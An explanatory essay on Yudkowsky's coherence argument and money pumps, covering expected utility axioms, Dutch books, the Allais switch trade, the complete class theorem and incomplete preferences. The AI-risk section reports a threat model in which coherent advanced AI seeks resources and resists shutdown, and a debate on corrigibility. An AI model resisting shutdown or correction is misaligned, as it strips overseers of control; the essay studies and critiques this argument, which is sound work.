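# Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and the money-pump argument

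## What the essay claims and how it entered arguments about AI risk

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and the discussion forum LessWrong republished it in 2019. The essay introduces expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, an agent gives every possible result a number, weights the numbers by probabilities and picks the action with the highest average. People who expect a highly capable AI to behave like such an agent often cite the essay as their reason.

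Yudkowsky opens by asking why anyone should expect an advanced AI to maximize expected utility. Nobody has seen such an AI, and the popularity of a formalism among academics is no reason for a machine to adopt it. Perhaps there is a better way to make decisions that uses nothing like probabilities or a utility function. He answers by looking at what happens to agents that choose in other ways. His thesis is that if an agent's behaviour cannot be seen as maximizing expected utility, the agent must somewhere be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. A person with circular tastes in pizza, for example, may pay a penny and end up with the slice they started with. This kind of argument is appealing because it judges the agent by what the agent itself cares about, and so needs no outside standard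 of rationality.

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An outcome, in this literature, is whatever the agent's preferences are about, which may be the state of the world at one moment or a whole history. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each; a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. On the behavioural reading in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the site's reference page on the subject, an agent prefers A to B if it takes A when both are on offer. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents the agent's preferences. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is then

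EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a traveller's utilities are 10 for a week at the seaside, 6 for a week in the mountains and 0 for staying at home. A gamble with an even chance of the seaside or home is worth 5 to her, so she would rather have the mountains for certain. If the chance of the seaside rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 7, so she takes it.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference allow such numbers. There are four conditions, or axioms:

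- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The traveller either ranks the seaside against the mountains or finds them exactly equal; she never lacks a verdict.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If the seaside beats the mountains and the mountains beat home, the seaside beats home.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers the seaside to the mountains, she also prefers a coin flip between seaside and home to a coin flip between mountains and home.
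- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. A 99% chance of the seaside, with home as the alternative, beats the mountains, and a 1% chance does not.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. To build this function, one assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. For the traveller, the mountains have a utility of 0.6. Continuity and completeness ensure that such a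 probability exists. Independence allows one to replace an outcome with its equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, which is why a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, and the theorem fixes utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point, much as one can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying the traveller's original numbers by 1.8 and adding 32 gives 50, 42.8 and 32. The even gamble is now worth 41, and she still prefers the mountains. Every such change leaves the mountains six tenths of the way from home to the seaside in utility. Yudkowsky therefore calls it meaningless to ask how much utility someone has scored by the end of their life.

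Yudkowsky notes that an agent can behave as if it maximized expected utility without having any numbers in mind. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who funds every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every one above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. This behaviour fits a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, and the administrator may never have let himself think of a price at all. The argument is about whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, and it doesn't settle what the agent should value.

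The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function but does not mention losses, so Yudkowsky's thesis needs a further argument that an agent that breaks the axioms loses something. Arbital primarily defines a "coherence theorem" as a result of the form "be consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens", but the page also allows results with no penalty and includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in its list. In the essay, Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, but admits that he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He concedes in a footnote that his own examples are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Much of the later dispute is about whether such a theorem exists.

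### From betting arguments to self-improving machines

The method is much older than the essay. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because a bookmaker can otherwise sell the believer a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together lose money whatever happens. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes applied similar reasoning to preferences in 1955. They imagined a man with circular preferences among three university posts. He will pay to move from each post to the next, so he can end up back where he began with less money. This is an early example of a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free.

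All of these authors were writing about rational people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) set out to derive expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning openings through which a system loses resources and gets nothing for them. In a talk on his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that an AI would remove its own vulnerabilities. Designers may start from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers, but a system that improves itself will look for places where it could lose something and repair them. On this view, all such systems converge on a "small class of rational economic systems".

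Omohundro went on to say that almost all of these systems would protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, though some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions, according to a November 2007 summary on Self-Aware Systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made these tendencies well known. In the essay, Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with a version of the circular-preference example, in which a person keeps taking taxis between three Californian cities.

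The dates on LessWrong can mislead readers because two of the best-known critiques are older than the repost. In December 2018, Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* referred readers to Arbital for a "good explanation" of the arguments, then disputed what they imply about goals. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, published a critique in February 2019. The LessWrong repost followed in May with the 2017 text, so it contains no reply to either of them.

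### The argument about AI risk

The philosopher Adam Bales credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring what he calls a "surprisingly simple argument" about future AI. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, takes it as far as the conclusion that advanced systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility. With the further step that makes it an argument about danger, it runs as follows:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
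2. Advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI systems will be coherent, that is, representable as maximizing expected utility.
4. So they will pursue goals in the world, and for the sake of those goals they will seek resources and resist shutdown.

Step 1 is the essay's thesis, and Yudkowsky asserts without much hedging that failing to be viewable as an expected-utility agent does "always correspond to employing dominated strategies". Step 2 appears only as a supposition. He asks what a machine intelligence would look like *if* we could not see it running in circles, and answers with a qualified version of step 3. Step 4 is not in the essay, although the reading list points to Arbital articles on the strategies that capable agents tend to converge on. That step comes from Omohundro and from Yudkowsky's other writing. Some people who accept that coherence matters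 do not accept the inference. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts concluded that the arguments do not show that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed, but do suggest some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in a system that is already slightly goal-directed.

The case for step 2 is in a companion article, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Yudkowsky's reasoning there requires only that something detects particular losses, not that the AI has read decision theory and wants to be rational. The AI may notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started, or its programmers may notice and object. A training process that rewards success will tend to remove the habit even if nobody notices it. Any optimization that is strong and general enough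 should therefore weed out behaviour when a clearly better alternative takes little computation to find.

It follows that people should not be able to predict any large failure of coherence in such an AI. The AI could find any failure simple enough for people to foresee, and a failure large enough for people to care about would do enough damage to be worth fixing. This still allows a good deal of incoherence. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI estimates the probability of a mathematical theorem, then a moment later gives a higher probability to the theorem together with a lemma useful for proving it. This breaks a law of probability, since two statements can never be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. It happens because thinking of the lemma made the theorem look more provable, and no reasoner with finite time can avoid every such case.

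Arbital also lists ways in which the claim could fail. Some incoherence may not harm the AI, in which case there would be no pressure to remove it. A form of training might produce great ability but leave one particular kind of incoherence in place, provided the AI's own efforts at self-improvement also leave it there. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power, and prevent it from modifying itself. Or there may be something undiscovered that is better than probability theory and expected utility. Yudkowsky advises that a safe method of development should not treat coherence as a "load bearing premise" without further safeguards. On a related Arbital page, he gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for human survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure.

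The essay itself acknowledges similar limits in less detail. Perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems because there are too many possibilities to consider. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI goes in circles because the way out is too hard to compute, we will not spot the circle either, so it may still make sense for us to treat the AI as coherent. The conclusion is also only an "interim answer". By default, barring special cases and at least approximately, expected utility is the best available guess about how a very capable machine would look from outside. This is much weaker than step 3 as people usually state it.

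### Yudkowsky's use of the argument in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo held a series of debates on Discord, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. In the transcripts, published that November, Yudkowsky explained the essay's purpose. He held that "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, conflicts with the structure of things that are good at optimization. He thought that exercises within an expected-utility framework would show this, but complained that his listeners then proposed to build a good optimizer without explicit expected utilities, as if those caused the problem. He had written the essay to show why this approach fails, and he admitted that "it has not sufficed to teach them".

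Ngo asked whether explicit reasoning about utility functions is what makes powerful agents dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that such reflection is at most a late stage. Earlier on, training an AI to do sufficiently difficult things trains it to stop working against itself. He again used fruit trades as an example: an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and trades an orange for an apple is wasting its effort. As training removes such errors, the parts of the system come to fit together locally, and the whole becomes "an imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure", which is utility. In this version of the argument, which involves no exploiter, an AI that can carry out long and difficult plans has had most of its incoherence trained away.

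Soares, summarizing what he took Yudkowsky to mean, added the qualification that the theorems don't determine which goal a coherent plan serves. He also said that a designer with enough understanding could build a mind whose plans always defeat themselves in one chosen respect, though nobody should expect such a mind to arise without deliberate design.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the evidence in their next conversation, Yudkowsky suggested taking agents whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility and working out, a few dozen times over, how to pump money from them or find money they would pass up. Ngo instead asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility, if it is a deep theory of intelligent agency. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolution had shaped for the savanna went to the moon, and the observation that people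 want some things more than others and act on what they think likely. He granted that these were not advance predictions, and said that simpler theories had usually made expected utility's deep predictions first.

Ngo called this a large warning sign, and he had a point about the version of the argument that Yudkowsky was now using. It claimed that training on hard problems produces something close to an expected-utility maximizer, which is an empirical claim about training that no theorem about preferences can establish. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, and that one has to reason from them even though their results are already known. He did not claim that his conclusion was as certain as physics. He told Ngo that if it had been a matter of thermodynamics, he would have said that nobody can build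 a perpetual motion machine, and there would have been no debate.

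## How inconsistent choices lead to losses in the essay's examples

Yudkowsky's examples involve pizza, fruit and coin flips. In each, he describes an agent whose choices fit no utility function, or no set of probabilities, and then shows something the agent has given up for nothing. Each example also depends on some assumption beyond the inconsistency, and these assumptions tend to get stronger as the examples get closer to expected utility.

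### Circular preferences

A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these tastes, since the number for onion would have to be higher than itself. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and the customer accepts each time. He ends up with the mushroom slice he was going to get anyway and has one cent less.

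There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties. A customer with any of these rankings might pay a cent for a slice he likes better, but he would never pay to end up with the slice he started with.

Preferences can form a circle even when each one has a sensible reason behind it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms of expected utility, imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, this person prefers the one with less sugar. But one lump and three do taste different, and then this person prefers the sweeter cup. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

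The pump works only if the agent holds at least one of the preferences strongly enough to pay for it. If a customer wouldn't pay a cent for a better pizza, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a stronger preference, such as not having one's house burn down. Gustafsson generalizes this into a principle that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, so they would still prefer X if it came with some sacrifice, perhaps a tiny one. Without this principle, an agent could escape every pump by never paying for anything.

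The agent must also care about the cent it loses. In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky says the cent can stand for the time spent moving slices around. Nobody else gains that time, and an effective agent could have used it to get something it wanted. Gustafsson allows the payment to be anything the agent cares about, and accepts that someone who does not prefer more money to less can willingly give it up without being irrational.

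This answer is incomplete. An agent with circular preferences paid the cent because it preferred pineapple and one cent less to mushroom, and it saw each of the next two swaps as a further improvement. It is therefore unclear why it should count the end state as a loss. The same problem arises if the agent loses time instead of money, because it still saw each swap that wasted the time as an improvement. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for AI Impacts, Grace (2021) raises the related possibility that incoherent "preferences" are only rules for choosing and imply no ranking of outcomes. The agent would then have no standard of its own by which it had lost.

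Yudkowsky can still defend the argument by comparing the outcomes directly. If the customer could have mushroom pizza with or without the cent, he would take the cent. He therefore prefers his starting position to the one his trades left him in, and the final position is better in no respect that he cares about. This makes the strategy dominated, provided that he cares about where he ends up and not about the swapping itself, since a person who enjoys taxi rides has not wasted the fare. For predictions about AI, the agent's own opinion may matter less because, as Grace notes, design, selection and competition can penalize waste that the agent does not mind.

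### Consistent prices

The pizza example needs only a ranking, but the example of Robert, a hospital administrator, uses numbers. He has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. Yudkowsky took him from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, a 2000 paper in which most subjects were angry at Robert for even considering whether to spend $1 million on a liver for a five-year-old.

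The $1 million liver will save one life, while a $100,000 dialysis machine will save three. Robert values money only for the lives it could save elsewhere, and he treats all dollars as interchangeable. If he buys the liver and turns down the machine, no price for a life explains both choices, because he is willing to pay $1 million for a life but not $34,000. He has also let people die for no gain, since the machine would have saved two more people and left him with $900,000.

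This reasoning relies on Robert having a single total to maximize. Suppose he values children more than old people, and moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. He saves six fewer people, but he has made no mistake by his own standard. If he then gives up one child to save two old people, something seems wrong, and Yudkowsky uses an example about fruit to show what.

Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so her trades have cost her three apples and gained her nothing. Let a be the value of an apple to her and o the value of an orange. If she makes each trade for its value, then:

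- the first trade requires 2o ≥ 8a, so an orange is worth at least 4 apples;
- the second requires 2a ≥ o, so an orange is worth at most 2 apples.

No positive value for an apple satisfies both.

Yudkowsky states the general result for any number of fruits but does not prove it. Suppose Alice will make any of her trades at any scale, so that she would also give 4 apples for 1 orange. Then either some set of positive prices justifies every trade she accepts, or some combination of those trades leaves her with less of one kind of fruit and no more of any other, but not both.

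The proof is a separating-hyperplane argument. With two fruits, one can plot every net result that Alice could reach by combining her trades, with the change in apples on one axis and the change in oranges on the other. These points form a wedge with its tip at zero. The pure losses fill the quarter of the plane in which neither fruit increases. If the two regions meet only at zero, a straight line through zero separates them, and its slope gives a rate of exchange that fits every trade. With more fruits, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and its coefficients are the prices. If the regions overlap anywhere else, some combination of trades produces a pure loss. Alice, for example, loses four apples if she makes the first trade once and the second twice. An agent that has made trades like these could always have done better by scaling some of them back.

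The result depends on scaling. Suppose each offer is all or nothing and comes only once, and Alice makes just the first two trades. She ends with 2 apples and 2 oranges. Her exchange rates are as inconsistent as before, but her only alternatives were 8 apples and 1 orange, no apples and 3 oranges, or 10 apples and no oranges, and none of these gives her at least as much of both fruits. If she wants two of each, she has done as well as she could. A utility function over whole baskets fits her choices, though no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges does.

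Yudkowsky acknowledges that Robert's budget can rule out options that cost less per life. Robert cannot take an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 per life. With $4 million left, he may also have to pass up an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million and instead save 8 lives for $4 million. In Yudkowsky's view, this only "messes up the elegance" of the result, since Robert still buys the best options he can afford.

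An allocation can save as many people as possible without implying a consistent price for a life. Suppose Robert can spend his $100 million either on one programme that costs $60 million and saves 700 people, or on two that cost $50 million each and save 500 people each. He saves the most people by funding the two smaller programmes, but no single price for a life explains that choice, because the larger programme he rejects costs less per life. The result holds only when every option is small compared with the budget, which is roughly the restriction Yudkowsky attaches to it.

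### Probabilities and Dutch books

If an agent's exchange rates between goods are consistent, we can express the value of each good in an abstract unit of utility. In the essay, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Suppose someone offers to trade this agent a coin flip for an apple, where heads wins an orange and tails wins three plums. The orange is worth 2 and the three plums are worth 1.5, both more than the apple, so the agent can tell that it will gain without knowing the probability of heads.

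Most gambles are not so easy. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by some weight and adds up the products, and he asks which weights keep it from throwing things away. Suppose that it gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, for the price of one apple. The agent values this at

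0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04,

and so it gives up a whole apple for four fifths of one. Weights that are too small do the opposite damage. If the weights for heads, tails and anything else sum to 0.9, an offer of 1.1 apples in every case looks worth only 0.99, and the agent refuses to swap one apple for 1.1. Only weights that sum to exactly 1 avoid both mistakes.

The argument here depends mostly on the assumption that the agent has weights at all, which Yudkowsky openly asks the reader to take as already proved. The agent must also apply its weights mechanically. If it noticed that it would get 0.8 apples either way, it would compare 0.8 with 1 and refuse, whatever its weights were.

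A Dutch book is a similar example that uses bets. The agent acts as a market-maker, setting a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens and buying or selling any number of tickets at that price. If its prices for heads and tails sum to less than $1, a bettor can make a certain profit by buying one of each ticket, and if they sum to more than $1, the bettor can do so by selling one of each.

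The same method gives the rule for conditional probability. Suppose an agent prices three tickets on two events, Q and R. It prices the first, which pays $1 if Q happens, at $0.60. It prices the second at $0.70; this ticket pays $1 if R happens, but the buyer gets a refund if Q does not happen. It prices the third, which pays $1 if both events happen, at $0.20. A bettor sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third.

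| What happens | First ticket | Second ticket | Third ticket | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q does not happen | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Q happens, R does not | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | $1 |
| Both happen | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | $1 |

The third ticket should cost $0.42, because the other two can be combined to give the same payout for that price. A buyer can spend $0.42 on seven tenths of a first ticket. If Q happens, this pays $0.70, exactly enough to buy a second ticket, which pays $1 if R also happens. An agent that sells the third ticket for $0.20 is therefore giving money away. More generally, the price of "Q and R" must equal the price of Q multiplied by the price of R given Q.

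No real bookmaker buys and sells tickets at the same price. Yudkowsky points out that this would be unwise, because a person who wants to buy a ticket may know something that the seller does not. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer.

But an agent might also refuse, on principle, to name a single price. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes a famous case from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could buy tickets on black only at a low price and sell them only at a high one, and the bets above could not be used to exploit them. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*,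 argue that such people are still open to money pumps under general conditions. Their argument makes only minimal assumptions about the agent, so refusing to name a single price may offer less protection than it seems to.

### The Allais switch trade

Nothing so far explains why an agent should multiply by weights and add in the first place. For a glimpse of the reason, Yudkowsky uses a case from the French economist Maurice Allais, with slightly altered numbers. People first choose between two gambles:

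- 1A: $1 million for certain;
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

The second choice halves both chances of winning:

- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing;
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A and 2B. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A means that

u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀.

Choosing 2B means that

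0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀.

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds for any three utilities, however quickly extra money loses its value. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, so these choices violate independence.

Yudkowsky introduces the Allais paradox as a psychology experiment in which people did not maximize expected utility. But Mongin (2017), in a history of the paradox, emphasizes that Allais offered it as an argument about "the rational man", not the "real man". Allais thought that a sensible person could choose 1A and 2B, and that the axiom was at fault. Answering him requires showing that these choices lead to a loss.

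Yudkowsky tries to show that these preferences lead to a loss with a trade he first published in 2008, with smaller sums, in *The Allais Paradox*. A switch, initially set to A, determines whether the agent will play 1A or 1B. In one minute, a coin flip will either end the game with nothing or let the agent play the selected gamble. Before the flip, the agent therefore faces the second pair of gambles. It prefers 2B, so it pays one cent to move the switch to B. If the coin ends the game, the agent has lost that cent. If the game continues, the agent faces the first pair and prefers 1A, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A. If it had left the switch at A, it would have had the same chance of the same prize and saved one or two cents.

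Defenders of Allais reply that certainty is worth something. Yudkowsky agrees that it helps people to make plans, but in this case they have only a minute to use it. He also grants that a person may value the feeling of certainty, and that this "genuinely does not fit into the expected utility formalism", but he insists that such a person is still giving up a chance at another $4 million. This is a weaker complaint than the one about the switch, because giving up one thing for another that one wants is not a dominated choice. A reader of the 2008 post replied that he would happily pay both cents, just as he does not regret paying for insurance that he never uses. If the cents really buy him peace of mind, he has lost nothing by his own standards. Yudkowsky's better point is that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to choose an option when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

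A more serious gap in the trade is that the agent does not foresee its own second choice. It pays to move the switch to B although, if the game continues, it will pay again to undo the move. Another reader pointed out in 2008 that, knowing he would switch back, he would leave the switch at A and keep his money. Similarly, if the pizza customer knew that accepting onion would lead him back to mushroom, he would stop at pineapple, having paid a cent for a topping he prefers to mushroom.

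Gustafsson calls it "myopic choice" when an agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one. He finds the standard money pump unconvincing because it relies on myopic choice, and losing to someone who knows more about the coming offers need not be a sign of irrationality. By his definition, a money pump must work on an agent that knew in advance which decisions it would face, and he constructs others that meet this condition. The switch trade does not meet it, because an agent with the preferences Allais defended keeps both cents if it looks one step ahead, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

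## Whether avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility

The essay defers the real argument for expected utility to Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that people usually cite and argued that none of them shows that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He concluded that there are no coherence theorems, if a coherence theorem has to show this.

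### What the theorems assume

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | Some utility function represents the preferences |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results satisfy a longer list of axioms | Some utility function and some set of probabilities represent them |
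| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain rules of reasoning | Degrees of belief work like probabilities |
| Dutch-book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the laws of probability lead to a sure loss |
| Complete class theorem | Every policy has a score in each possible state of the world | An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

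None of the first three involves losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities may still have no preference between two jobs.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility. For example, a doctor may not know whether a patient is ill. Treatment is worth 8 if the patient is ill and 5 if not, doing nothing is worth 0 if ill and 10 if not, and a half dose is worth 3 if ill and 7 if not. A coin flip between treating and doing nothing is worth 4 on average if the patient is ill and 7.5 if not, so it dominates the half dose by being better in both cases. No probability of illness makes the half dose the best choice either, because it is at least as good as doing nothing only if illness is at least 50% likely, and at least as good as treatment only if illness is at most about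 29% likely. In finite problems like this one, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a nonzero chance.

However, the example gives the doctor numerical scores from the start. Thornley objects that the theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences. If the doctor cannot compare a longer life with a less painful one, there are no scores to work with and the theorem does not apply. In its usual form, the theorem also values the coin flip at the average score of its outcomes, so it assumes expected utility wherever the chances are known. It derives only the probabilities for the unknown states.

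John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the essay against critics who attack only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He points out that Yudkowsky never mentions that theorem and that the results behind the essay derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. This is a fair answer to the complaint about assumed probabilities, but it does not answer objections to completeness, which Savage and Wald also assume. Wentworth thinks the real coherence theorem has not been discovered yet. He relies on the number of different results that support expected utility, but they are weaker evidence than they seem if they all assume completeness.

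Rohin Shah thought Thornley had overreached and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. The theorem concerns an agent that can name, for any two states of the world, the price it would pay to move from one to the other, and that never loses money overall on a round trip. If this agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it will not pay to move from Z back to X, because the full round trip would cost it money.

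Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but it only rules out circles of strict preference. Gustafsson gives a variant of his coffee example that the theorem does not rule out. Someone who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preference. Shah also acknowledged that his set-up assumes completeness, since his agent always has a price.

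Much of the remaining disagreement was about wording. Shah held that an English summary of a theorem need not list every condition, and Thornley replied that adding "complete, transitive preferences" would have taken only one clause. Another critic said one might as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that their assumptions can fail. None of this affects the argument about AI, which depends on whether an agent can avoid losses while breaking one of the axioms. If it can, step 1 of the argument is false.

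Gustafsson notes that an agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms, and still not be pumped for a certain loss. One example is an agent that compares two lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst outcome only if those chances are equal. This agent would pay a fixed sum to remove a vanishingly small risk, which Gustafsson considers almost as bad as a certain loss. Completeness matters more, because his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

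### Agents with incomplete preferences

Someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She may still pick one when she has to, but her choice doesn't show that she ranks the two as equal.

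In a simple money pump, she owns the egg and can swap it for the album. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up a dollar short, but she doesn't have to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she follows it, then after giving up the egg she will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

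The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the choices she will face. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B while she preferred B to C. It rules out B only if B is worse than A, and by transitivity C is then worse than A too. With foresight, she would have kept A rather than go on to a choice between two worse options.

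Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which is meant to compel her to lose. She again starts with the egg, and her preferential gap is wide enough that two dollars don't close it. She knows in advance that she will face up to four choices:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, or go on.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, or go on.
3. Take the album in exchange for the egg, or go on.
4. Keep the egg for free, or take the album and pay $1.

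He reasons backwards from the last choice, where she might take either option and so might end up with the album minus a dollar. At the third choice, she takes the album, because that avoids the risk and going on offers nothing she prefers. The second choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might pick either. At the first choice, going on could leave her with the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She therefore pays the dollar as a precaution, although she could have kept the egg without paying by refusing every offer.

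The argument assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and Thornley's policy violates it. The agent will not take the album minus a dollar at the fourth choice, because it has already turned down the album, and it will not pay $2 at the second, because it has already refused to pay $1. Since it will avoid both losses, it has no reason to pay at the first choice. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the same assumption.

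Gustafsson considers a rule much like Thornley's, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that the rule never requires acting against a preference, and that it would defeat his pump if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan at the fourth choice, when the earlier options are gone and the loss is a sunk cost. He may be right about rationality, but the argument about AI depends on a prediction about how AIs will behave. An AI with a memory can follow the rule, and the pressure against waste that is supposed to produce coherence would favour doing so.

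Incomplete preferences may also save an agent effort. One of Thornley's readers suggested that settling a comparison could take a hundred times as much thought, while settling it arbitrarily risks making preferences intransitive. Gustafsson answers a related worry by comparing the agent to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This reply addresses the memory an agent would need but not the time, and an agent has no reason to settle a comparison if the effort would outweigh the gain.

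Wentworth came to incomplete preferences from economics, where an idealized financial market does not waste resources, yet in general no single utility function describes it. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he proposed treating such a system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee trades only for something it prefers to what it has, so the simple pump doesn't work on it. Thornley points out that this rule is too cautious. If the committee could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

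Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members of such a committee have reason to make agreements that fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two trades the committee will be offered. In one trade, the first member gains 3 units of utility and the second loses 1. The other trade does the reverse. Because each member can veto a trade, the committee refuses both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. A committee that makes enough such agreements will give its members' utilities fixed weights, and so behave like a single expected-utility maximizer.

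Sami Petersen denies that preferential gaps lead to dominated strategies, and his *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems about agents that keep their gaps and still avoid such strategies. The coin-flip case helps show how this could work. An agent that compares whole plans can see that accepting either trade is better for both members than refusing both, and can adopt that plan without ranking anything else. A reader of the paper objected that this only moves the problem, because an agent that commits to a plan at the outset closes its gaps then instead of one by one.

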